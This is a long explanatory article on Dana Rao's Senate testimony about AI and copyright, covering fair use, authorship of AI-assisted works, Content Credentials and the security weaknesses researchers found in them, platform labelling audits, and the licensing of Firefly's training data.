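# Dana Rao on Content Credentials, AI training data and a federal right against AI impersonation

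## Dana Rao's career at Adobe and the proposals he took to the Senate

Dana Rao is an American lawyer who ran the legal department of Adobe, the company behind Photoshop and the PDF format, from June 2018 to September 2024. As AI image generators that could turn a typed sentence into a convincing picture appeared during those years, Rao became one of the more visible corporate voices on what the law should do about them. In July 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee that digital content should carry Content Credentials, signed records of who or what made a file and how it was edited. He also told the subcommittee that a company could build a good image generator from licensed pictures, as Adobe did with Firefly, the family of models it launched in March 2023. Finally, he asked Congress to create a federal right that artists could use against people who impersonate them with AI.

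### From patents to policy

Rao earned degrees in electrical engineering from Villanova University and law from George Washington University, then became a patent attorney at Fenwick & West. He next spent eleven years at Microsoft. According to Adobe's *Dana Rao* (2024), its official biography of him, he oversaw all patent matters there for the entertainment and devices division. He moved to Adobe in 2012, headed intellectual property and litigation for six years, and became general counsel in June 2018. He later also became chief trust officer, which put him in charge of law, policy and security. His organisation included the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a membership group Adobe founded in 2019 to promote Content Credentials.

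Rao had long been interested in AI and ownership. In SpotDraft's *From Engineer to Top Lawyer at Adobe and Microsoft with Dana Rao*, a podcast from March 2025, he recalled that his 1997 law journal article dealt with who owns the output of a neural network. He had also tried to change a statute before. While he ran Adobe's litigation, he and his counterparts at Google, Oracle and Cisco set up a coalition against firms that buy patents to sue over them, and he testified to the judiciary committees of both houses. The bills died in the Senate, but Rao considers the campaign a success because it changed how people talked about such lawsuits.

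Rao left Adobe in September 2024, according to *Dana Rao*, his author page on the company blog. Gloria Chen, Adobe's chief people officer, ran the legal department in the interim. In May 2025 Adobe named Louise Pentland, previously general counsel of the streaming company Roku, as chief legal officer, according to Governance Intelligence's *Adobe appoints former Disney and Roku lawyer Pentland as CLO* (2025).

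### The hearing of 12 July 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property held two hearings on AI in the early summer of 2023, one on patents and then, on 12 July, one on copyright. Christopher Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, chaired the subcommittee, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was its senior Republican. Coons opened the copyright hearing by playing a song called "AI, AI", set to the tune of "New York, New York". ChatGPT had written the words, and another AI tool had produced the singing in Frank Sinatra's voice. Coons said the rights holders had all agreed to it.

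The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), records testimony from five witnesses who disagreed widely. Ben Brooks spoke for Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion had trained on about two billion images from the web, with no arrangement to pay their creators. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who had worked on Marvel films, told the senators that AI companies had taken almost everything she had made. She demanded consent, credit, compensation and transparency. Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, whose business depends on licensing, saw no reason why AI developers should not buy licences like everyone else. Matthew Sag, an Emory University law professor who specializes in fair use, thought the existing law mostly adequate.

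Rao's own seat was an awkward one. Adobe's customers were the artists, and Adobe had just released a generator of its own. His position tried to serve both. AI needs a great deal of data, he argued in the *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (2023), both to be accurate and to avoid bias: a model that has only ever seen male lawyers will draw a man when a user asks for a lawyer. So governments should support access to data. In return, creators should get protections that they did not yet have:

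- a Do Not Train tag, a marker in a file's Content Credentials that asks AI developers not to train on the work, and which Congress could require others to carry along with the file;
- copyright for works made partly with AI, backed by a record of which parts a human made;
- attribution that lasts, through a duty on platforms not to strip a creator's name from a file;
- a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR right, against people who intentionally and commercially use AI to imitate an artist;
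- provenance requirements in AI legislation, covering everyone who makes, uses or distributes content.

He also suggested that a federal right of publicity could deal with copied likenesses. He described a business idea Adobe was testing, in which customers would pay an artist for the use of a model trained to reproduce that artist's style.

Rao was speaking as Adobe's officer, and the proposals suited Adobe. Most of them relied on Content Credentials, which Adobe had developed and was promoting, and a firm with its own library of licensed pictures had less to lose from a Do Not Train tag than one that scraped the web. Adobe's interests may help explain why none of the proposals would require developers to ask permission before training, which was what Ortiz wanted most, though those interests are not an argument against the proposals. Rao was vague about how developers should get their data.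 In his written replies after the hearing, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, he supported access "through fair use or other means".

### What existing law covers

Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. In Rao's example, nobody can own the idea of a book, but a painting of a book is an expression that someone can own. Copyright doesn't protect style either, so a painter can sue over a copy of one of her paintings but not over a new painting merely because it is in her style.

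Artists could accept that rule when imitation took years of practice, but a generator does the same thing in seconds. Ortiz testified that AI companies had encouraged users to put artists' full names into their prompts, and that one Polish artist's name had appeared in prompts more than 400,000 times.

Fair use, a doctrine that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act of 1976, sometimes allows even protected expression to be copied without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken, and the effect on the original's market. Much depends on whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it gives the material a new purpose or character.

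Rao applied this separately to AI training and to AI output. In training, as he described it, a developer feeds hundreds of millions of images through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces for a given prompt. Because the result is software, which is very different from a picture, he thought courts would typically find the use transformative. He said that a generator's output is a new image, not old ones pasted together. But if an output was substantially similar to a picture in the training set, he regarded it as unsettled whether fair use would still apply.

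Sag drew a similar conclusion from older cases. Courts had allowed search engines and plagiarism detectors to copy whole works because those systems do not pass the authors' expression on to anyone. He argued that the same is usually true of training, provided that the outputs don't resemble the inputs. Harleston and Ortiz rejected this approach and called unlicensed training illegal.

The exchange most relevant to Rao's case began when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether training could be fair use if the output competes with the artist's own work. She had in mind *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, decided that spring, in which the Supreme Court sided with a photographer against the Andy Warhol Foundation. Sag answered that the test is whether someone has taken too much of the artist's original expression, not whether the new work replaces the artist's commercially. *Warhol* supported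 Blackburn more than he allowed, because the Court did count it against the foundation that its licensed print served much the same purpose as the photograph, as a magazine portrait of Prince. If Sag is right, copyright does not protect Ortiz when a generator fills the market with pictures in her style, so long as none is close to a particular picture of hers. Rao meant the FAIR right for this situation. It also let him sympathise with artists without conceding that training on their work was unlawful. After leaving Adobe he spoke more frankly about training, telling SpotDraft that fair use "may be the right answer", though he expected years of litigation ending in the Supreme Court.

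The right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice, is a matter of state law and varies by state. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota told the hearing that about half the states had such laws, and that victims of faked recordings had little recourse in the other half. Harleston wanted a single federal right that would override the state laws.

Different rules apply to different parts of Coons's song. Copyright protects the melody of "New York, New York", so he needed permission to use it. Publicity law, which varies by state, determines whether he needed permission to imitate Sinatra's voice. Nobody owns the style of the lyrics, as distinct from the actual words.

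### The cat in the car

The same distinction between idea and expression determines who, if anyone, owns an AI-generated picture. Rao gave the example of the prompt "cat driving a 1950s sports car through the desert". He said the person who types this has supplied an idea. The AI then generates the expression, including whether the cat is a Siamese or a tabby, what colour the sky is and how many cactuses there are. Because copyright exists for human creators and no human made those choices, the raw picture may have no copyright.

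Inspired by the testimony, Tillis used an AI tool during the hearing to generate a picture of a cat in a 1960 Corvette with a surfboard, and he held up his phone to show it. The tool had given him four pictures to choose from, each a different expression of his idea that he had not worked out himself.

Rao said that most artists do not stop at the raw picture. An artist might repaint the car with ordinary tools, add mountains and put a second cat in the passenger seat. Or she might make the whole scene by hand and use AI only to swap a cactus for a desert tree. Rao argued that her own contribution should be copyrightable in both cases, but that she would have to prove which parts were hers, and he offered Content Credentials as the proof. Harleston said that a song with an AI-generated passage has a copyright as a whole, but anyone may extract that passage and use it. The same logic would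 protect the mountains in the desert picture but let anyone use the original cat.

Rao's argument is weaker for more detailed prompts, as his own example shows. He listed whether to draw a convertible or a pickup truck among the choices left to the AI, but by then he had shortened the prompt from "sports car" to "car", and "sports car" rules out the pickup. Each added word leaves the AI fewer decisions, so a long enough prompt could arguably count as expression. Rao accepted this in his written answers. He thought the prompts people typically used were too general, but that future ones might be precise enough for parts of the output to count as the user's expression.

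The U.S. Copyright Office has since taken a position close to Rao's. He had already endorsed its registration guidance of March 2023, which requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and claim only the human part. The Office went further in a January 2025 report, which its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarises. The report concluded that copyright covers AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". National Law Review's *The Copyright Office’s Latest Guidance on AI and Copyrightability* (2025) lists three ways to meet this standard, each of which the cat picture can illustrate. An artist may use AI as an assistive tool, as with the swapped cactus, feed in a drawing of her own that remains visible in the result, or creatively arrange or modify what the AI produced, as with the mountains and the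 second cat.

Prompting alone does not qualify a work for copyright, even if the prompting is repeated. The Office compared repeated prompting to the "sweat of the brow" theory, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*. Under that theory, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Feist*, labour by itself earns a copyright. Like Rao, the Office left open the possibility that prompting could qualify in future. The passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) limits the finding to "current generally available technology".

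The courts have dealt only with the extreme case, in which no human contribution is claimed. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). In June, *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?* (Greenberg and Ganir, 2026) still treated the appeals court's ruling as the governing decision. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so his defeat offers very little guidance to an artist who uses AI for part of a picture. Both camps in the authorship debate had asked the Court to address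 works that are substantially but not wholly AI-generated, but it did not, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026).

Copyright for AI-assisted work was the item on Rao's list that least needed action from Congress. The Copyright Office found no case for changing the statute. It already accepts that the human's share of a mixed work can be protected, though the artist still has to show which share that is.

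## How Content Credentials work and why Rao preferred them to deepfake detection

Adobe's first idea for dealing with deepfakes, realistic media that someone has faked or altered, was software to spot them. Rao told the Wall Street Journal in a 2023 interview, republished by To Vima, that this had not worked. People would trust a detector only if it was right about 99% of the time, he said, but Adobe saw "more like 60%".

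Even a deepfake detector that is 99% accurate may not be accurate enough. Suppose one picture in a hundred is fake, and the detector correctly identifies 99% of fakes and 99% of real pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, it will catch 99 of the 100 fakes but also flag 99 real ones, so half of its warnings will be wrong.

Rao also complained that detection comes too late, because millions of people may have believed a lie before anyone labels it. This is an objection to when platforms run detectors, since checking every file on upload would avoid the problem. He didn't expect detection to succeed in the long run, either. In *How Adobe plans to help you spot a deepfake* (Barrett, April 2023), he said that trying to stop bad actors was an arms race and "frankly, insoluble".

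So Adobe looked instead for a way to help honest people prove what is true. Rao feared that people who had been fooled often enough would stop believing real pictures too. A detector does little for a photographer whose genuine picture nobody believes, but a record of where the picture came from gives her evidence she can show. Rao also gave a political reason in *Just the facts*, arguing that neither technology companies nor governments should decide what is true, so readers should get the facts about a file and judge for themselves.

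### The CAI and C2PA

Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the CAI in November 2019, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards body. A separate organisation, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the technical standard. Adobe set up C2PA in February 2021 with Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, and C2PA published its first specification in January 2022. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee during 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026, according to C2PA. Twitter had joined in 2021 but left after Elon Musk bought the company.

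The CAI had 1,500 members when Rao testified in July 2023. In April 2024 Rao said it had over 3,000, and Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) gave 3,700 that October, just after he left. The latest count, from C2PA (2026) in February, was more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" using Content Credentials. That presumably includes the CAI, since five months earlier C2PA had described itself as a collaboration of about 300 organisations and individuals. Joining is free, so these figures are better evidence of support for Content Credentials than of their use.

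### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, sets out what happens next. (Version 2.4 followed in April 2026.)

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. They might cover the camera model, the time and the location, and include a thumbnail.
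2. It computes a cryptographic hash, a short string derived from the bytes of the file. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, so the hash ties the statements to this exact picture. C2PA calls this a hard binding.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It embeds the whole bundle in the JPEG. The technical name for the bundle is a manifest, and the everyday name is a Content Credential.

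A reader's software can then check the picture. It recomputes the hash, which will not match if someone has altered the image, and verifies the signature, which will fail if someone has altered the claim. It also checks that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, because anyone can sign a file. Rao compared the result to a nutrition label. The reader can click a small "CR" symbol on the picture to see who made the picture, when, and with what edits.

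Now the picture editor uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post. The editing software writes a second manifest, which records the edit and names the original photograph as its "parent ingredient". It computes a new hash because the picture has changed, then signs the new manifest. A reader can see both the camera's record and the AI edit.

When the newspaper posts the picture on social media, the platform shrinks the file to save bandwidth. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that any such re-encoding breaks the hash, even if the picture looks the same. The platform could sign a new manifest noting that it had resized the picture, but more often it drops the record altogether. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that such losses are common.

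C2PA's answer is to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online repository and give software a way to find it. The newspaper can put an invisible watermark in the picture, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that encodes an identifier. Software reads the identifier from the shrunken copy and fetches the stored manifest. Without a watermark, software can compute a fingerprint from the picture's general appearance and search for a near match. Near matches can be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person review them. Either way, the recovered manifest describes the file before the upload, so its hash will not match the shrunken copy, and the reader is relying on the watermark or fingerprint to connect the two.

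This recovery step is optional, and it works only if someone prepared for it before the upload. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless describes a signed record combined with a watermark as the most promising option. It describes fingerprints as too unreliable for public labels but useful to investigators. If anyone can use the software that reads watermarks, however, attackers can query it repeatedly to learn how to defeat it.

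Watermarks and credentials avoid the guesswork of detection, but they work only for files that somebody chose to mark. People can try a detector on any file, and Rao told the Journal he welcomed further research on detection.

### What a valid credential proves

If the flood picture passes every check, the reader knows who signed it and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. The photographer could still have staged the scene or photographed a different street, so the checks do not prove that the street flooded. C2PA says it makes no judgement about whether the recorded information is true, and Young and colleagues say that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

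Rao usually acknowledged this limit. He told the Journal that viewers would always have to decide for themselves what to believe. But in April 2024 he wrote that people would soon "know instantly whether something they see online is real or fake", which Content Credentials cannot make possible even in principle.

Content Credentials depend on the equipment to deliver the more modest guarantee. Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, and by 4 September it had confirmed a fault, according to the company notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended its C2PA service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems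 Alone* (2025) explains. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's own checking tool still reported the signature on a Z6 III forgery as valid months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Another approved tool reported the same signature as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

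The Nikon case comes from a broader security analysis by a team mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one author from the National Security Agency. The team examined the specification, several checking tools and C2PA's programme for certifying products, and used formal methods to analyse the protocol mathematically. Two of the findings would matter to a newspaper. An attacker can replace a file's trusted timestamp without detection, which could help to pass off a photograph of an old flood as new. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the hash did not cover the part of the file containing the GPS location. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and an approved tool displayed the false location without a warning.

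They also found that credentials can expire. According to the specification, the record in its camera example "would remain valid indefinitely", but an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA had already explained that a credential without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid once the signer's certificate expires. Signers can prevent this by adding a timestamp before then, but that doesn't help an archive that received the file without one.

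C2PA says its certification programme, launched in 2025, gives assurance that products follow the specification and meet security requirements, but Golaszewski and colleagues say it certifies products without technical review. They acknowledge that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right wherever a forger has something to gain, at least until checking for revoked certificates becomes compulsory.

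### Does the label travel?

Removing a credential takes no skill, unlike forging one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept a video's credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

The Content Credentials label can be removed from content. Rao told the Senate that it "travels with the content wherever it goes", but elsewhere in the same testimony he limited this to platforms that support Content Credentials and asked Congress to forbid platforms from stripping attributions. According to C2PA's own security guidance, the standard offers no protection against complete removal.

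Several groups have tested how platforms handle AI-generated content. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters confirmed that a Sora video carried a credential and then posted it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger audit the same month and repeated it in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In the most recent test, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten AI tools to make pictures and videos of a person walking down a street.

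| Test | What the testers uploaded | What platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video to eight platforms | One platform, YouTube, in the video's description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts across five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos across five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
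| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, making 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%) |

Labelling has probably improved. In its second audit, Indicator found higher rates on every platform except Instagram, which then labelled 14 of 17 files in the September test. But the tests used different mixtures of AI tools, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Adobe's files did no better than average in September. Platforms labelled four of the seven uploads, and X labelled none of them.

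The system also works less well in ordinary use than labels on test files suggest. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts annotate 500 posts, most found through searches on subjects such as war and elections. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

There is less sign of progress on keeping the record than on adding labels. All eight platforms in the Post's test removed the credential. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the original provenance signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently attached a new record of its own label. Andy Parsons, who runs content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. Removing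 the credential also removes anything else stored in it, including the artist's name and the Do Not Train tag.

All four tests used AI-generated material, so they measured how well platforms expose fakes. Rao's original aim was to help honest people prove that their pictures are real, which depends on how platforms handle signed photographs from cameras. If platforms treat those photographs as they treated the Post's video, the proof will be gone before most readers see the pictures.

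### Pictures without labels

Rao accepted that forgers won't use Content Credentials, but said they don't have to for the system to work. He expected readers to get used to seeing credentials on important news and to be sceptical of any that lacks them. He told the Journal that nobody needs proof of a cat in a hat, but that people would expect it for important events.

This answer depends on honest news reliably arriving with its credentials intact. As long as platforms strip them, a reader who follows Rao's advice will doubt the real flood picture as much as a fake one. Young and colleagues warn that people may discredit authentic media because it has no provenance. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that platforms label it as AI. To counter this, they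 propose showing readers which part of the picture changed, which a one-line "AI" label doesn't do.

The other serious objection is privacy. The Journal asked Rao about a photographer who documents an abuse under a dictatorship. He replied that credentials are optional, and that she could leave out her name while still recording the time, the place and the edits. He accepted the trade-off that viewers might trust the picture less. Leaving out her name protects her less than he implied, because the police may be able to use the time and place to work out who was there.

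Some of the standard's privacy protections also weaken its security. C2PA allows a file to leave its location data out of the hash so that someone can remove it later, which let researchers falsify the Pixel's location. C2PA also made checks for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that both choices were unnecessary because additional signatures could handle the removal of location data, and published lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than the online checks C2PA permits.

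### From promises to legal duties

Rao made the case for provenance to governments as well as companies. He supported a federal task force on deepfakes, and in September 2023 Adobe joined the voluntary AI commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated with technology companies. Adobe also joined the AI Elections Accord, a February 2024 agreement among technology companies to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Rao wrote that Adobe was proud to take part, but he did not describe any role of his own in negotiating the accord. He also wrote that Adobe had advised on President Biden's executive order on AI and on the EU's AI Act.

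Indicator's tests of the platforms give little reason to trust voluntary promises. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its results confirmed such commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Rao had not relied on them alone and asked Congress for provenance requirements in 2023. The duties that now exist come from the EU and California.

In the EU, the AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had a four-month grace period that ended this month. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and those who use it to make deepfakes must disclose that they did. The disclosure rule exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover many social media users. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes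 as one way for the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that regulators expect such labels, but the law does not strictly require them.

California's act has also applied since 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it covers generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool. The tool only has to recognise the company's own output, which is much easier than the deepfake detection Adobe gave up on.

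The provision closest to Rao's request has not yet taken effect. From 1 January 2027, BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large platforms in California to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The Post reports that they must also make this data conspicuously available to users, which means they can't discard it when a file is uploaded. Camera models first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must give users the option of including a hidden provenance record in their pictures.

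## Firefly's licensed training data and Rao's position on consent

Adobe chose Firefly's training data before any American court had decided whether AI training needs permission. It used pictures it already had a licence for, instead of scraping the web as Stability AI had done. Most came from Adobe Stock, its marketplace where photographers and illustrators upload pictures for customers to license. In PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Head of Legal Explains the Company’s Confidence in Firefly*, Rao says Adobe did this because copyright law was uncertain and its creative customers worried about companies training on their work without permission.

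Moderators filtered the pictures before training to keep copyrighted and branded material out of Firefly's output. The narrower dataset made the model harder to build. Rao told Coons that Adobe had to put "more computer science behind it" to reach the quality it wanted, and later wrote to Tillis that the approach had needed extra testing and work to reduce bias. By January 2024, Rao considered the second version of Firefly better than its competitors.

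Rao said Adobe was willing to indemnify its enterprise customers because it knew what it had trained Firefly on. If someone sues one of them for infringement over a Firefly picture, Adobe takes over the defence and covers some of the cost, according to VentureBeat's *Adobe Stock creators aren’t happy with Firefly*. Rao thought an indemnity was worth less from a company whose model still had copyright problems, because the customer would still get sued, which he said was "not fun".

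### Rao's lists of training data

Rao described Firefly's data differently on different occasions, sometimes within a single document.

| Occasion | What Rao said Adobe had trained Firefly on |
|---|---|
| Written testimony, July 2023 | Adobe Stock only, with openly licensed and public-domain pictures as possible additions |
| Opening statement at the hearing | Adobe Stock, openly licensed and public-domain pictures |
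| Reply to Coons, same hearing | Adobe Stock only, for the version then on the web |
| Written answers after the hearing | Adobe Stock only (two answers); all three sources (two answers) |
| Company blog, September 2023 | All three sources, plus "moderated generative AI content" |

Rao used "openly licensed" to mean pictures whose owners had licensed them without restriction. He may have confused the test version online in July 2023 with the commercial version, which had not yet been released. According to Adobe (2026), the first commercially released model used all three sources.

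None of those three sources carries much legal risk. The discrepancy matters mainly because Rao wanted the public to rely on descriptions like these. Tillis asked whether AI companies should have to publish records of everything they train on. Rao preferred a lighter requirement to name any known datasets or accurately describe the types of data. He argued that developers often use datasets that other people have merged from several sources, and can't easily tell what is in them.

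*Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (Meyer, 2023) reproduces the September list, which mentioned AI-generated pictures but not who had generated them. Seven months later, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that some were made with tools from the same rivals whose scraping Adobe had contrasted with its own methods. Contributors had used tools such as Midjourney and uploaded the results to Adobe Stock. By then the library held some 57 million AI-generated images, about 14% of the total, according to Digital Trends.

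Adobe replied that AI images from other platforms made up only 5% of Firefly's training images, as Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*. The 5% covers all outside generators together, so Midjourney's share could be much smaller. A spokesperson also said Adobe screens copyrighted content, trademarks and artists' names out of Stock uploads, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

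Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, thought the Midjourney images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe but did undermine the idea that it was unique (Berkman Klein Center, *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images*, 2024). That seems right. If training on scraped pictures is usually lawful, as Rao believed, training on images generated by a model that learned from them is unlikely to be worse. But Rao had also told the Senate that creators liked Firefly because it respected other creators. Artists whose work Midjourney had scraped may have influenced Firefly too, without being asked or paid.

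Adobe still considers contributors' AI images for training, and those images counted towards the payments it made to contributors in September 2026. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, which Adobe trained on more than a billion images. The sources include commercially licensed collections, private datasets from other third parties, the public OpenImages collection, public-domain pictures from sites such as Flickr, and images Adobe generated itself. The EU's form covers synthetic data only if the developer made or commissioned it, so the summary doesn't show how many AI images came from contributors.

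Ortiz wanted much more detail. She told the senators that artists cannot get consent, credit or compensation unless they can find out whether their work is in a dataset. Stability AI had not asked artists for permission, but it had trained on an open dataset that anyone could search by name or image address. Under Rao's standard, an artist could learn what kinds of pictures Firefly was trained on but not whether hers were among them.

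### What Stock contributors agreed to

After the hearing, Tillis asked Rao to explain Adobe's "opt-in approach" to training data, and Rao did not correct that description in his answer. Stock contributors had accepted a contract that, in its March 2022 version, let Adobe use their work for "developing new features and services", but they had never opted in to AI training specifically. Adobe says its terms with contributors permit it to train Firefly.

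Several contributors objected on the record in June 2023. Eric Urquhart, who joined Adobe Stock in 2012, said nobody was thinking about AI then. Dean Samed, who had uploaded over 2,000 images, did not recall being notified that Adobe was training a model, and complained that it was using contributors' work to compete with them. Rob Dobi, who had photographed abandoned buildings for twenty years, said he had seen Firefly pictures that could pass for his own. The artists mainly argued that Adobe should have warned them and let them opt out, even if the contract didn't require it.

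Most of the lawyers VentureBeat consulted thought Adobe had a strong legal position. Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex called the language in Adobe's terms very broad. Nathaniel Bach, an entertainment lawyer, was more cautious, because courts have disagreed about whether old contracts cover technologies that nobody foresaw, such as DVDs and streaming. Rao's word "licensed" is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the photographers agreed to the training. Even if Adobe is right about the contract, a photographer who signed it in 2012 made no decision about AI.

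Contributors still cannot opt out, according to Adobe's 2026 FAQ. In *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* (2025), a post on Adobe's forum, a contributor pointed out that contributors had also written the descriptive tags for their pictures, which gave Adobe the pairs of text and images that a generator needs.

Adobe pays contributors a yearly bonus, at its discretion, and made the fourth payment on 17 September 2026. It bases the amount on how many of a contributor's files it considered for training over twelve months and how many licences it sold for those files in that time. If Firefly reduces sales of stock pictures, as contributors fear, it will also reduce the bonus. Rao wrote to Tillis in 2023 that he had not yet seen a licensing structure that solved the problem of pay.

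### Fair use in court since 2023

Rao expected courts to find most training transformative, though he was less sure about cases where outputs closely resemble the originals. He therefore did not think the law required Adobe to license its training data, but licensing let the company sell Firefly without waiting for the courts to decide.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco each found that training generative models was highly transformative. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He added that in many cases a developer could lose because its model floods the market with competing works, even if none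 of them copies a particular book. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described that theory as unsettled in autumn 2026.

The developer lost in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that has since closed, trained its search tool on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence. This was the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026.

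The Third Circuit called *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing research platform, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use, while the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

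So far, Rao's prediction has held for generative models in the trial courts, but his reasoning was incomplete. He argued that a model is transformative because software is very different from a picture. Ross's search tool was also software, and very different from a headnote, yet Ross lost. Rao also treated similar outputs as the main open question, whereas the judges have cared about how the developer obtained its copies and whether its product competes with the originals. Licences address both concerns, so Adobe's cautious approach has held up better than Rao's legal theory.

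### Opting out and opting in

Rao's proposal for artists who don't want to train anyone's model was the Do Not Train tag. It was meant to work like this:

1. The artist turns on Content Credentials in Photoshop and selects the option not to allow training.
2. Photoshop writes the tag into the picture's signed metadata.
3. The artist publishes the picture, and the tag stays in the file.
4. A crawler collecting pictures for a training set reads the tag.
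5. The developer leaves the picture out.

The third step often fails because platforms strip the metadata, and the fifth was voluntary. Coons asked whether Congress should require the tag, and Rao replied that Congress could mandate carrying it "wherever the content goes". Such a mandate would bind the platforms that host pictures, but a developer could still read the tag and ignore it. Rao said only that crawlers would respect the tag with support from industry and government, and that Adobe was talking to other companies, including Stability AI.

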